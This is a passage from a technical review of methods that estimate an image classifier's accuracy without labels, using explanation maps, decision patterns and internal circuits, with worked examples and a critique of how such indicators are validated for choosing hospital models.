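In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) compare the maps that separately trained networks give for the same image. They split the training data into five parts and train five networks, each with a different part left out. For every image, they compare the map from the network that did not train on it with the maps from the other four. The distance between two maps is one minus the absolute value of their rank correlation over the parts of the image.

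They sort the distances into two sets. One contains the pairs in which both networks classify the image correctly, and the other contains the pairs in which exactly one does. They ignore pairs in which both are wrong. The first measure, mean generalisability or MeGe, uses only the first set:

MeGe = 1 / (1 + average distance when both are correct)

The second, relative consistency (ReCo), measures how well a threshold on the distance separates the two sets. For a threshold γ, let a be the share of both-correct pairs among all pairs with distances up to γ, and let b be the share of one-correct pairs among all pairs with distances above γ. ReCo is the largest value of a + b − 1 over all thresholds.

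Suppose the distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 for the pairs in which both networks are correct, and 0.25, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 for the pairs in which only one is correct. The average of the first six is 0.28, so MeGe is 0.78. The best threshold is 0.6. Six of the eight distances at or below it come from pairs in which both networks are correct, and both distances above it come from pairs in which only one is, so ReCo is 0.75 + 1 − 1 = 0.75.

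MeGe and ReCo both require labels, because computing them depends on knowing which predictions are correct. Fel and colleagues designed them to judge explanations, and tested them on networks damaged by adding noise to the weights of some layers or by training with 5%, 10% or 30% wrong labels. Both scores fell as the damage increased. A standard measure of whether a map reflects the network's behaviour did not fall, because a map can faithfully describe a bad network. They did not measure how well either score predicts accuracy, and did not include average confidence in the test.

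A further experiment gives a reason to doubt that the scores could rank models by accuracy. Fel and colleagues compared ResNet-18 with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose outputs can never change by more than their inputs do. All the networks had an accuracy of about 78% on CIFAR-10, give or take four points, but their ReCo scores were very different:

| Explanation method | ResNet-18 | 1-Lipschitz network |
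|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| SmoothGrad (input gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| RISE (effect of hiding random parts of the image) | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |

Judged by SmoothGrad, the 1-Lipschitz networks look far better than ResNet-18. Judged by Grad-CAM++, they look clearly worse.

A hospital could make a label-free version of MeGe by comparing maps whenever two networks predict the same class, whether or not they are right. This version would have the same weakness as simple disagreement, because copies that learn the same shortcut would highlight the same pen mark and get a high score. Some images may also produce consistent maps for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which studies networks that predict how authentic people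 find an image, notes that odd shading or textures could lead separately trained models to focus on the same places.

### Consistency within a class

Kabilan Elangovan and Daniel Ting proposed the C-Score, which requires only one network, for medical images in April 2026. The score measures whether a network uses the same regions in different patients with the same disease, according to their abstract as reproduced by ScienceToStartup (2026), a website that assesses the commercial potential of research. The score compares the maps of every pair of images in a class using soft IoU, and gives extra weight to the strongest parts of the maps and to confident predictions.

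Soft IoU is usually the sum of the smaller of the two maps' values at each position, divided by the sum of the larger values. For example, if the maps have values (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) at three positions, their soft IoU is 0.8/1.2 ≈ 0.67.

The C-Score needs labels, because it is computed only on correctly classified images. The abstract calls it annotation-free because radiologists do not have to outline anything. The score also leaves out misclassified images, which an accuracy estimate has to count. Suppose a classifier finds 60 of 100 cases of pneumonia, all with a large shadow in the lower right lung, and misses the 40 with shadows elsewhere. The explanation maps for the 60 are nearly identical, so the C-Score is high. A better classifier that finds all 100 would have maps that highlight different places, and so would get a lower score.

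Using the predicted class instead of the true one would remove the need for labels, but the maps could then agree even when the predictions are wrong. For example, if a classifier labelled every X-ray "normal" because of the same printed marker in the corner, its maps would agree perfectly.

Comparing maps from different images is also difficult in principle. Two maps can highlight the same place because of different features, or different places because of the same feature, so Fel and colleagues compare maps only for the same image. The C-Score suits chest X-rays better than ordinary photographs because the lungs are always in roughly the same position, but disease can still appear anywhere in them.

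Elangovan and Ting computed the C-Score for six mapping methods and three convolutional networks over 30 epochs of training on chest X-rays, and compared it with AUC. They report several ways the two can diverge, including one method's maps collapsing while AUC is at its peak. In one case, ScoreCAM's maps deteriorated one checkpoint before the AUC of a ResNet50V2 collapsed. They call this an early warning, but one example among 18 combinations of network and method does not show how often such a warning would be false. Their abstract includes no comparison with average confidence, which is one component of the score.

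*ConsensusXAI* proposes a similar score, the consensus alignment score, which measures how well explanations agree within a class. The score is meant to spare clinicians from reviewing maps one by one, not to estimate accuracy.

### Decision Pattern Shift

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, avoid the problem of position by comparing channels. Two tumours in different places give different Grad-CAM maps, but a network may recognise both through the same channels. For an image x and a class c, the contribution of channel k is its Grad-CAM weight multiplied by its average activation:

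p_k = w_k × average of A^k over all positions

In the earlier two-channel example, both averages are 1, so the contributions are 0.5 and −0.25. The list of contributions for all channels is the image's decision pattern. If the network averages each channel and then applies a single linear layer, as many convolutional networks do, the contributions add up to the logit of class c, apart from a constant term and a scale factor.

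The method scales each training image's pattern to length 1 and averages the patterns of each class. Decision Pattern Shift (DPS) is then the cosine distance between an image's pattern and the training average for its class:

DPS(x) = 1 − cos(p(x), average training pattern of class c)

The measure is 0 when the prediction for an image relies on the channels in the usual proportions. Averaging it over images gives a value for a class or a whole dataset.

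Deng, Li and colleagues tested DPS with versions of VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and 50 classes of ImageNet. They compared each test image's DPS with its loss minus the average training loss of its class. The correlation across images was at least 0.78 for every network and dataset, so a straight line accounted for at least 61% of the variation in this difference. They also found strong linear relations for whole classes and whole datasets.

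These correlations do not validate a label-free measure, because c is the true class of each test image. The label determines which logit the pattern explains and which training average the pattern is compared with. The loss also depends on the label. A low logit for the true class raises the loss and often means that the contributions to that logit have changed, so some correlation is to be expected.

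The label also helps to separate the classes. Suppose a tumour classifier's last layer has three channels, with weights of 2, 1 and 0 for "tumour" and 0, 1 and 2 for "normal". If an image has an average activation of 1 in every channel, its pattern is (2, 1, 0) for "tumour" and (0, 1, 2) for "normal". The cosine similarity of these patterns is 0.2, although the image is the same. In tests with a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the average similarity within a class was 0.97 for these patterns and 0.89 for plain activations. The average similarity between a class and its closest neighbour was 0.11 for the patterns and 0.54 for plain activations. Part of this advantage comes from choosing the weights with the correct label.

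A theoretical argument for the correlation relies on approximating the loss around the average training logit of the true class, which works poorly for overfitted networks. If a class has a typical training probability of 0.999, and its logit on a test image is 8 lower while the other logits stay the same, the loss is 1.38 but the approximation gives 0.04. The argument also concerns the sum of the contributions, whereas the cosine distance ignores their overall size. Deng, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the two quantities differ, so the strength of the correlation is an empirical finding.

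They used the shift in plain activations as a baseline, and it correlated with the loss gap about as well as DPS did. They report that DPS has the advantage of ignoring harmless changes. In one comparison, nearly 40% of the correctly classified images had a large shift in activations but a small DPS. They did not compare DPS with average confidence or test how well DPS estimates accuracy.

Wrong training labels weaken the measure because they distort the class averages. For a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-100, the correlation was 0.930 with clean labels, 0.855 when 20% of the training labels were wrong, and lower still at 40%. This matters for overfitted classifiers because the wrong labels a network has memorised also affect its reference patterns.

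For a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, the distribution of DPS also moved upwards as image corruptions reduced accuracy further, from snow (a reduction of about 25%) to blur (50%) and low contrast (70%). It hardly moved on photographs from another collection, STL-10, where accuracy fell by less than 20%. There are only a few of these cases, and they also depend on the true labels.

### Replacing the true class with the predicted class

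A hospital without labels would have to calculate DPS for the predicted class. This changes what the measure can detect. In the tumour classifier with three channels, suppose training scans with a tumour have average activations of 3, 1 and 0.5, and normal ones have 0.5, 1 and 3. The training patterns are then proportional to (6, 1, 0) for "tumour" and (0, 1, 6) for "normal". The following three target scans all show a tumour:

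| Scan | Average activations | Prediction | Confidence | DPS, true class | DPS, predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 3, 1, 0.5 | tumour | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Unclear | 1.9, 1, 2.1 | normal | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Faded stain | 0.5, 1, 3 | normal | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

The faded tumour produces the same activations as a normal scan, so its pattern matches the "normal" average exactly. DPS reveals the error when computed with the true class, but is zero when computed with the predicted class. The predicted-class version therefore misses confident errors in which one class looks like another, as does average confidence. It also misses the unclear scan, even though the classifier's confidence on that scan is low.

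An experiment by Deng, Li and colleagues illustrates the risk. They trained a network on digits whose colour largely indicated their class, then tested it on digits with random colours. DPS formed several clusters, because each colour activated the pattern of the class it had accompanied in training. If red had accompanied the digit 3, the network would probably label a red 7 as a 3 and use its usual pattern for 3. DPS calculated for the predicted class would therefore be small, despite the error.

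The label-free version would still detect images whose patterns match no class. It is an open question whether this adds information about accuracy beyond what confidence provides. An experiment could settle this by calculating both for the same networks and target images.

One can also compare the distributions of explanations on source and target images, without assigning any image to a class. A difference between the two distributions is called an explanation shift. It can show that the classifier has started to use its features differently, but not whether its accuracy has changed. If more scans at a new hospital have the "normal" pattern, the cause could be healthier patients or faded stains that hide tumours. If a new scanner strengthens one channel in every image, all the patterns change, but the predictions may all stay correct.

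### Whether stability belongs to the network

A consistent map is evidence about a network only if the map depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by changing networks' weights and training data. Some methods failed, as Elangovan and Ting (2026) recount in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*. One of them, guided backpropagation, acted as an edge detector regardless of what the network had learned.

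An edge detector would give the same map for every retrained network, so MeGe would be 1 however accurate the networks were. Fel and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in methods that multiply the gradient by the image. On ImageNet, doing so raised the input gradient's MeGe from 0.40 to 0.50. They attribute such gains to the image, which is the same for every network.

Even methods that do depend on the network can disagree about which network is more stable. Elangovan and Ting trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They compared each network's maps at epoch 8, before fine-tuning, with those at epoch 19, near its end. The comparison covers only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both points, so it requires labels. The table gives the average IoU of the two maps, weighted so that rare diseases count more:

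| Network | Accuracy at epoch 19 | IoU, LayerCAM | IoU, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 93.6% | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| InceptionV3 | 97.3% | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| ResNet50V2 | 97.3% | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability is a property of the combination of a network and an explanation method, and that testing only one method is not enough to call a network stable.

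They call the three networks equivalent because every AUC was above 0.99, but the networks' accuracies differ. Choosing the network with the most stable Grad-CAM++ maps would select DenseNet201, with a regret of 3.7 points, while choosing by LayerCAM would select one of the two best networks. ResNet50V2 has the least stable maps with both methods but is tied for the highest accuracy, so stable maps were not necessary for accurate predictions. Three networks are too few to estimate a correlation between stability and accuracy. Fine-tuning raised the AUC of all three networks, so some change in their maps may have been an improvement.

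### Explanations and accuracy during training

Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanation maps become more stable as a network's accuracy rises, as they should if generalisation makes explanations more stable. For *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, they trained VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny from scratch on three sets of 80 ImageNet classes and kept ten checkpoints from each run. The 90 checkpoints had accuracies from about 10% to 80%.

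They evaluated Grad-CAM and CRAFT, a method that breaks a network's activations into recurring components and measures how much each contributes to the prediction. One group of metrics measured sensitivity, which is how much an explanation changes when the image changes slightly. Grad-CAM's sensitivity rose strongly with accuracy in VGG16 and ResNet50 but was low and stable in ConvNeXt-Tiny, apart from a small increase late in training. CRAFT's sensitivity rose most in ConvNeXt-Tiny. The paper's abstract contradicts these results, reporting that sensitivity fell as training progressed for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny.

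The other metrics were no more consistent:

- Grad-CAM maps became more concentrated as accuracy rose in VGG16, and to a lesser degree in ResNet50, but not clearly in ConvNeXt-Tiny.
- Removing the components that CRAFT rated as important affected the predictions more as accuracy rose in ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, but not in VGG16.
- The correlation between a region's score and the effect of removing it had no consistent relation to accuracy for any network.
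- Tests that randomise the weights gave values near zero for Grad-CAM at every accuracy. Göller and colleagues consider these tests unsuitable for it.

The study was about the quality of explanations, so it did not try to predict accuracy or use average confidence as a baseline. Its checkpoints come from only nine training runs, and within a run, any measure that keeps rising or falling will correlate with accuracy. Even so, the direction of the Grad-CAM result is a problem for the hypothesis. A developer who kept the VGG16 checkpoint with the steadiest maps would tend to choose an early one with low accuracy. Comparing different networks this way would also be unreliable, because ConvNeXt-Tiny had the steadiest Grad-CAM maps and VGG16 the least steady, whether or not their accuracies differed.

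## Measures computed from internal circuits

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for a given behaviour, such as recognising tumours. It covers more of the computation than an attribution map, which shows which parts of an image influenced a prediction, or Decision Pattern Shift, which uses the channels of a single layer. Two networks can give an image the same label with the same confidence but compute it through different components, so circuits might contain information about accuracy that the outputs lack.

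### Extracting a circuit

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between patches, and a small fully connected network. These components are the nodes of a graph, and an edge joins two nodes if the output of one feeds into the other.

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inside-Out*, measure an edge's importance by replacing its signal with the average signal over the dataset. The edge's weight is the resulting change in the class probabilities, averaged over images:

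c(e) = average of KL(probabilities without edge e, original probabilities)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. Suppose a classifier's two logits differ by 2, so it gives "tumour" a probability of 0.88. Removing edge A reduces the difference to 0.4 and the probability to 0.60, which gives A a weight of 0.26. Removing edge B reduces the difference only to 1.6 and the probability to 0.83, so B's weight is 0.01. The calculation needs no labels because it only compares the network's outputs with one another.

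Removing every edge in turn would be slow, so the method estimates all the weights together from gradients, which makes the circuit less exact. A circuit should be faithful (it reproduces the network's behaviour) and complete (it contains every component the network uses). *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in work on language models, the method of removing signals and the measure of success both affected which attention heads ended up in the circuit, and no single combination of the two recovered all of a known circuit.

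The supplement to *Inside-Out* compares extraction methods on ImageNet by their average distance from perfect faithfulness. The distance was 0.10 for the most faithful method, 0.33 for the one the paper uses and 0.73 for random edges. Peng, Ma and colleagues rejected the most faithful method because it took too much computation.

### Dependency Depth Bias

The first measure in *Inside-Out* is for choosing a model before deployment. Dependency Depth Bias (DDB) compares how much a network relies on its deep and shallow layers when it processes the unlabelled target images:

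DDB = log(total weight of deep edges / total weight of shallow edges)

The best version counts only edges that lead directly to the output. If edge A starts in a deep layer and edge B in a shallow one, DDB is log(0.256/0.0102) = 3.2. The reasoning is that deep layers represent abstract features, while shallow ones respond to colours and textures, which are more likely to change between datasets. The model with the highest DDB should therefore be the best choice.

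The candidates were vision transformers, each trained from one of six starting points, one random and five pretrained. Different training settings produced up to 144 candidates for each source dataset. For PACS, the researchers trained on one of four picture styles and tested on each of the others. They did the same with four camera locations in Terra Incognita, a collection of animal photographs. For Camelyon17, they tested the tumour classifiers on images from two new hospitals.

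The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and true performance, averaged over the results for individual tasks in the supplement. Performance is F1 score for Terra Incognita and accuracy for the others.

| Measure | PACS (12 tasks) | Camelyon17 (2 tasks) | Terra Incognita (12 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on source data | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Average confidence | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
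| Average thresholded confidence | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Meta-distribution energy | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| DDB | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

DDB has the highest average on all three datasets, but its lead is large only on Terra Incognita. On PACS, a developer could rank the candidates almost as well by their accuracy on labelled source images. At one of the two new hospitals, average thresholded confidence ranked the tumour classifiers slightly better than DDB did (0.76 compared with 0.73). The comparison leaves out the nuclear norm and other measures of class spread, which ranked tumour classifiers much better than confidence did in earlier work.

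The candidates varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. On PACS, the randomly initialised networks averaged 20% accuracy on new styles, while those with the best pretraining averaged about 70%. A hospital choosing among several good models would have a harder task because their accuracies would be closer together.

Peng, Ma and colleagues also designed DDB using the tasks on which they tested it. They found the contrast between deep and shallow layers by relating circuits to target performance, and they compared several boundaries between the two by the correlation each produced. According to the summary on the website Papernotes, the average rank correlation was 0.86 with the best boundary and 0.74 with the worst. A test on new datasets with the boundary fixed in advance would be better evidence.

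### Circuit Shift Score

The second measure, the Circuit Shift Score (CSS), is for monitoring one deployed model. It measures the distance between the model's circuits on source and target images. The best version uses the rank correlation between the two lists of edge weights. For example, if four edges have weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 on source images and 0.60, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.05 on target images, the second and third edges swap ranks and the correlation is 0.8. A lower correlation means a larger shift, so accuracy should be lower.

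These are the correlations with true performance that Papernotes reports, with the best baseline for each dataset:

| Target datasets | CSS, R² | CSS, rank correlation | Best baseline | Baseline, R² | Baseline, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.91 | 0.98 | Average thresholded confidence | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Satellite images | 0.72 | 0.75 | Meta-distribution energy | 0.43 | 0.72 |
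| Camelyon17 | 0.52 | 0.81 | Meta-distribution energy | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| ImageNet variants | 0.95 | 0.96 | Average thresholded confidence | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The Camelyon17 result is the most impressive. It covers 34 tissue slides from five hospitals, and the baselines were almost useless on them. The PACS result is weaker than it looks, because its nine target datasets are only three picture styles, each split randomly into thirds. CSS had no real advantage on the ImageNet variants.

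As with an explanation shift, a change in the circuit does not always mean that accuracy has dropped. In the dark-patch example, CSS would be the same under covariate shift and label shift, even though accuracy differs between the two.

Two versions of the *Inside-Out* abstract give different average gains. The one in the conference proceedings reports 13.4% for DDB and 34.1% for CSS, while the one on the conference's programme page, probably an earlier version, reports 11.0% and 45.3%. The proceedings figures are differences in points on a score that averages R² and two kinds of rank correlation. DDB scored 0.766 against 0.632 for source accuracy, and CSS scored 0.811 against 0.470 for average thresholded confidence.

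### Circuit Alignment Score

In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) propose a measure for ranking models without target images. They expect a network to generalise well if it recognises a class through the same circuit in different kinds of images and uses different circuits for different classes.

They insert small trainable modules called adapters at several layers of a pretrained network and train only these and the last layer. To find the circuit for a class, they set one adapter unit at a time to zero and measure how much the output for that class changes on images of the class. They keep the units with the largest effects in each layer, 30 of them for PACS. They then set each of these to zero again and draw an edge from it to every selected unit in the next layer whose activation changes enough. For transformers, they also include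 attention heads.

A function called a graph kernel gives the similarity of two circuits as a number from 0 to 1, in this case by counting the small tree-shaped patterns they share. For circuits from two datasets, the Circuit Alignment Score (CAS) is

CAS = average similarity for the same class − average similarity for different classes

Suppose the tumour circuits from two hospitals have a similarity of 0.8 and the normal circuits 0.7, while the similarities between tumour and normal circuits are 0.3 and 0.2. CAS is then 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50.

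The method needs no target data, but it does not rely on the model's weights alone, as the abstract claims, because extracting the circuits requires labelled images from several sources. In the PACS tests, the researchers trained on three styles, compared the circuits from those three with one another, and kept the fourth style for measuring accuracy. With only one source dataset, there is nothing to compare, and the rank correlation with accuracy fell to between 0.39 and 0.52. A developer with labelled scans from one hospital therefore could not use the method properly. Like gradient-weight alignment, CAS gives a model the same score for every receiving hospital.

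Banerjee and colleagues trained 48 models, one for each combination of four architectures, four training objectives and three forms of regularisation. Three of the objectives encourage a network to treat different datasets alike. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and accuracy on the dataset left out of training.

| Measure | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
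| CAS | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on source data | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Agreement-on-the-line (ALine-D) | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| SVCCA | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| RSA | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The last three are activation-similarity measures, which compare the activations that two datasets produce in a network, but not how the network computed them. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA) compare the similarities or distances between images. SVCCA finds the main directions in each set of activations and measures how strongly they correlate.

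CAS did much better than these measures, but unlike them, it uses circuits and also uses labels to separate same-class from cross-class similarity. The study has no baseline that makes the same subtraction with plain activations, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from circuits. In the tests by Deng, Li and colleagues, plain activations did about as well as decision patterns.

The comparison with *Inside-Out* is also uncertain. For vision transformers on PACS, Banerjee and colleagues list rank correlations of 0.91 for CAS, 0.89 for DDB and 0.98 for CSS. The DDB and CSS figures almost exactly match the results in *Inside-Out*, which suggests they come from that paper's models. In addition, CSS tracks one model across datasets instead of ranking different models.

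When the target images were cartoons, the most accurate of the 48 models ranked in the top five by CAS, the top seven by source accuracy and the top 18 by average thresholded confidence. The researchers chose how many units to keep based on the resulting correlation with target accuracy. On PACS, the rank correlation was 0.71 with 5 units per layer, 0.88 with 30 and 0.83 with 164.

### The ranking guarantee

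Banerjee and colleagues prove that the CAS ranking becomes reliable as the number of datasets grows. Suppose two models' true average scores differ by m, and the difference varies between datasets with standard deviation σ. With M independently drawn datasets, the probability of ranking the models in the wrong order is at most σ²/(M m²). If m is 0.05 and σ is 0.10, this bound is 4/M, which falls to 10% with 40 datasets. With the three datasets available in PACS, the bound is above 100% and therefore gives no guarantee.

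The theorem is about the order of the models' true CAS values. To extend it to accuracy, the researchers assume that a model with higher average accuracy across datasets always has a higher true CAS. They prove only that, under further conditions, a network with perfect accuracy on every dataset has stable and distinct circuits. For real networks, they checked the assumption empirically and acknowledge that it holds only approximately. Their check uses the same correlations as the table, so the theorem adds no independent evidence that CAS tracks accuracy.

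### Source circuits and new images

A circuit found on source images may not be the one that determines predictions on target images. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, using 270 small transformers that classified strings of parentheses. The training strings either were correctly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could classify them correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting. The test strings had equal numbers but incorrect nesting, so each model's predictions on them showed which rule it had learned.

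Models with attention heads that tracked nesting in the training strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to new strings. But disabling some of these heads made the models more likely to apply the rule. The effects of disabling a head also correlated only weakly between the training strings and the new strings. An internal pattern can therefore be a useful indicator even if it doesn't cause the behaviour it predicts.

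Some one-layer models classified the new strings by their first symbol alone, although they didn't do this on familiar strings, where they were more than 99% accurate. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues conclude that a leftover circuit with no detectable effect on source data can still affect predictions on new data. CAS could miss such a circuit because it uses only source images. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that analysing individual circuits often doesn't produce signals that predict failures in real use, and propose measuring properties of the whole system instead.

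### Overfitting

Neither *Inside-Out* nor the CAS study tested overfitting separately from distribution shift, because both compared their measures with accuracy on images of a different kind from the training images. A separate test would vary the degree of overfitting, for example by adding wrong training labels, and measure accuracy on new images from the source distribution.

Both studies tracked their measures during training. Papernotes reports that in *Inside-Out*, DDB rose from 2.6 to 4.1 in a model that generalised well and stayed near −0.9 in one that did not. This result could help with choosing a checkpoint, but it doesn't show how DDB changes when a network becomes more confident without becoming more accurate.

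Because of how it is defined, DDB can rise without any change in accuracy. In the example with edges A and B, suppose further training triples all the logits, with and without each edge. Every prediction stays the same, but A's weight rises from 0.26 to 0.85 and B's falls from 0.010 to 0.004, so DDB rises from 3.2 to 5.3. DDB could therefore rank the more overfitted of two equally accurate networks as better.

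### Computing cost

The supplement to *Inside-Out* reports that, on the same graphics processor, a batch of 32 images took 123 milliseconds for the single pass that average confidence needs and 1,585 milliseconds for circuit extraction. For 10,000 images, that is about 40 seconds versus a little over eight minutes. Calculating DDB or CSS from an extracted circuit adds only about 52 milliseconds. A hospital could easily spare this time when choosing a model, but continuous monitoring would take about 13 times as much computing time as averaging confidences.

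CAS requires far more computation. Extraction takes about 2,400 passes per class for the vision transformer that Banerjee and colleagues used, and about 6,200 for a ResNet-50. The developer also has to train the adapters. All three measures require access to the network's internal components, so a hospital that receives only predictions and confidences from a vendor cannot compute them.

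## Testing an indicator before using it to choose a model

An indicator can do well in a published test and still lead to a poor choice of model, because many tests don't measure how good the chosen model is. A hospital can avoid this by testing indicators on its own candidate models or by labelling some of its own images. Even a few labels are often more useful than the best indicator.

### Measures of success

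Suppose there are M models. Model m has accuracy a_m, and the indicator gives it the value e_m.

- The mean absolute error is the average of |e_m − a_m|. It makes sense only for indicators that estimate accuracy directly.
- The Pearson correlation is the covariance of e and a divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and −1 when they lie on a falling one. Its square is the R² of a straight-line fit.
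- The Spearman correlation, the usual rank correlation, is 1 − 6 Σ d_m² / (M(M² − 1)) when there are no ties, where d_m is the difference between a model's rank by the indicator and its rank by accuracy.
- Regret is the highest accuracy among the candidates minus the accuracy of the candidate that the indicator selects.

Here is a case with three models:

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Absolute error | Rank by accuracy | Rank by confidence |
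|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 84% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 78% | 93% | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 80% | 79% | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The mean absolute error is 6 points. The squared rank differences add up to 6, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. Choosing by average confidence selects B, with a regret of 4 points, while picking a model at random would have an expected regret of 2 points.

The Pearson correlation is −0.63, so R² is 0.40. Someone who saw only R² would not know that the relation runs the wrong way. *ODP-Bench* gives a more extreme example, an indicator with an R² of 0.88 and a Spearman correlation of −0.91. In another example, a few models with very low accuracy raised R² to 0.91, although the Spearman correlation was only 0.48.

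Regret depends on the candidate models as well as the indicator. Without model B, selecting by average confidence would pick A, and the regret would be zero. A single regret figure is therefore weak evidence of how good an indicator is, and a useful test averages regret over many target datasets and sets of candidates.

### One model on many datasets

Researchers often test an indicator by corrupting a test set more and more strongly and following one model's accuracy. The following constructed figures show why success in this test does not carry over to choosing a model:

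| Corruption | Accuracy, A | Confidence, A | Accuracy, B | Confidence, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 84% | 78% | 93% |
| Mild | 74% | 76% | 70% | 89% |
| Medium | 64% | 66% | 60% | 84% |
| Strong | 52% | 54% | 48% | 78% |

For each model, confidence and accuracy lie exactly on a rising line, so both correlations are 1. But B has higher confidence and lower accuracy in every row, so choosing by confidence always selects the model that is 4 points less accurate. Each correlation describes how one model moves along its own line as corruption changes, so it doesn't test the comparison between lines that choosing a model requires.

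An indicator can track one network's accuracy across datasets and still may not rank different networks correctly on the same dataset. In the 2025 comparison by Deng and colleagues, average confidence tracked the accuracy of each of three CIFAR-10 networks across corrupted datasets, with an R² between 0.82 and 0.93. But when they used it to rank 65 networks on CIFAR-10 images with heavy noise, its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.05.

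Some tests do compare models, but only models with the same architecture. According to *ODP-Bench*, most of the correlations in such tests are above 0.95. The benchmark itself mixes architectures, with 1,444 trained models, 29 target datasets and ten indicators. These are some of its Spearman correlations:

| Target images | ATC | Difference of confidences | Nuclear norm | Agreement-on-the-line | COTT |
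|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| NICO++, new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | 0.63 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| CelebA, one group of faces | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
| CheXpert, one group of patients | 0.05 | −0.75 | 0.33 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

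ATC stands for average thresholded confidence, and COTT for confidence optimal transport with a threshold. The last two rows use only the group on which models usually do worst. In the CelebA training photographs, most people with blond hair are women, so networks tend to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. In the benchmark's tests on one category of PACS at a time, which involve no such misleading association, five indicators had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

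The CheXpert result is the most worrying for a hospital. On these chest X-rays, three of the five indicators in the table tended to rank worse models higher.

### Other faults in validation

A test may include many models but few independent ones. The 30 CheXpert models come from six combinations of architecture and pretraining (two architectures, three kinds of pretraining), each trained with five random seeds. If an indicator is unrelated to accuracy, its Spearman correlation over M independent models has a standard deviation of 1/√(M − 1), which is 0.19 for 30 models but 0.45 for six. If models that differ only in their seed behave almost identically, the true standard deviation is closer to 0.45, and a correlation of 0.5 could easily be chance. Checkpoints from one training run cause the same problem.

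Datasets can also be near-copies of each other. The 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet all contain the same test photographs, so a line that fits them well has been tested on only one set of photographs and 19 kinds of corruption. In one plot by Deng and colleagues, average thresholded confidence and the difference of confidences both departed from such a line on sketches and ObjectNet. A fairer test is to fit the line on some kinds of shift and measure its error on a different kind.

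Tuning on target labels makes an indicator look better than it is. Suppose a researcher tries 20 independent versions of a useless indicator on ten models. Each version has about a 5% chance of reaching a Spearman correlation of 0.56, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one will. Several of the circuit measures had settings that their authors chose by looking at the correlation with target accuracy. Researchers also have to decide in advance whether a higher value of the indicator predicts higher or lower accuracy. Meta-distribution energy had a correlation of −0.83 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images in *ODP-Bench* but 0.54 on CheXpert, so reversing its sign to suit one dataset would have made it misleading on the other.

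Many studies also leave out the simplest baseline, which is to choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-out source images. Neither *ODP-Bench* nor the comparison by Deng and colleagues includes it, which makes some results hard to interpret. Average thresholded confidence uses a threshold set to reproduce each model's source accuracy, so on target images just like the source images it returns that accuracy. Its correlation in *ODP-Bench* was 0.99 on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles the source data, and source accuracy alone might have done as well.

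### A comparison by regret

*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) measures regret directly and includes source accuracy. Its main subject is CODA, a method for choosing which images to label, but CODA can also select a model before anyone has labelled anything. This initial selection, called CODA's prior, works as follows:

1. For each image, add up the class probabilities from all the candidates. The class with the highest total is the consensus label.
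2. For each candidate, count how often it predicts each class among the images with each consensus label.
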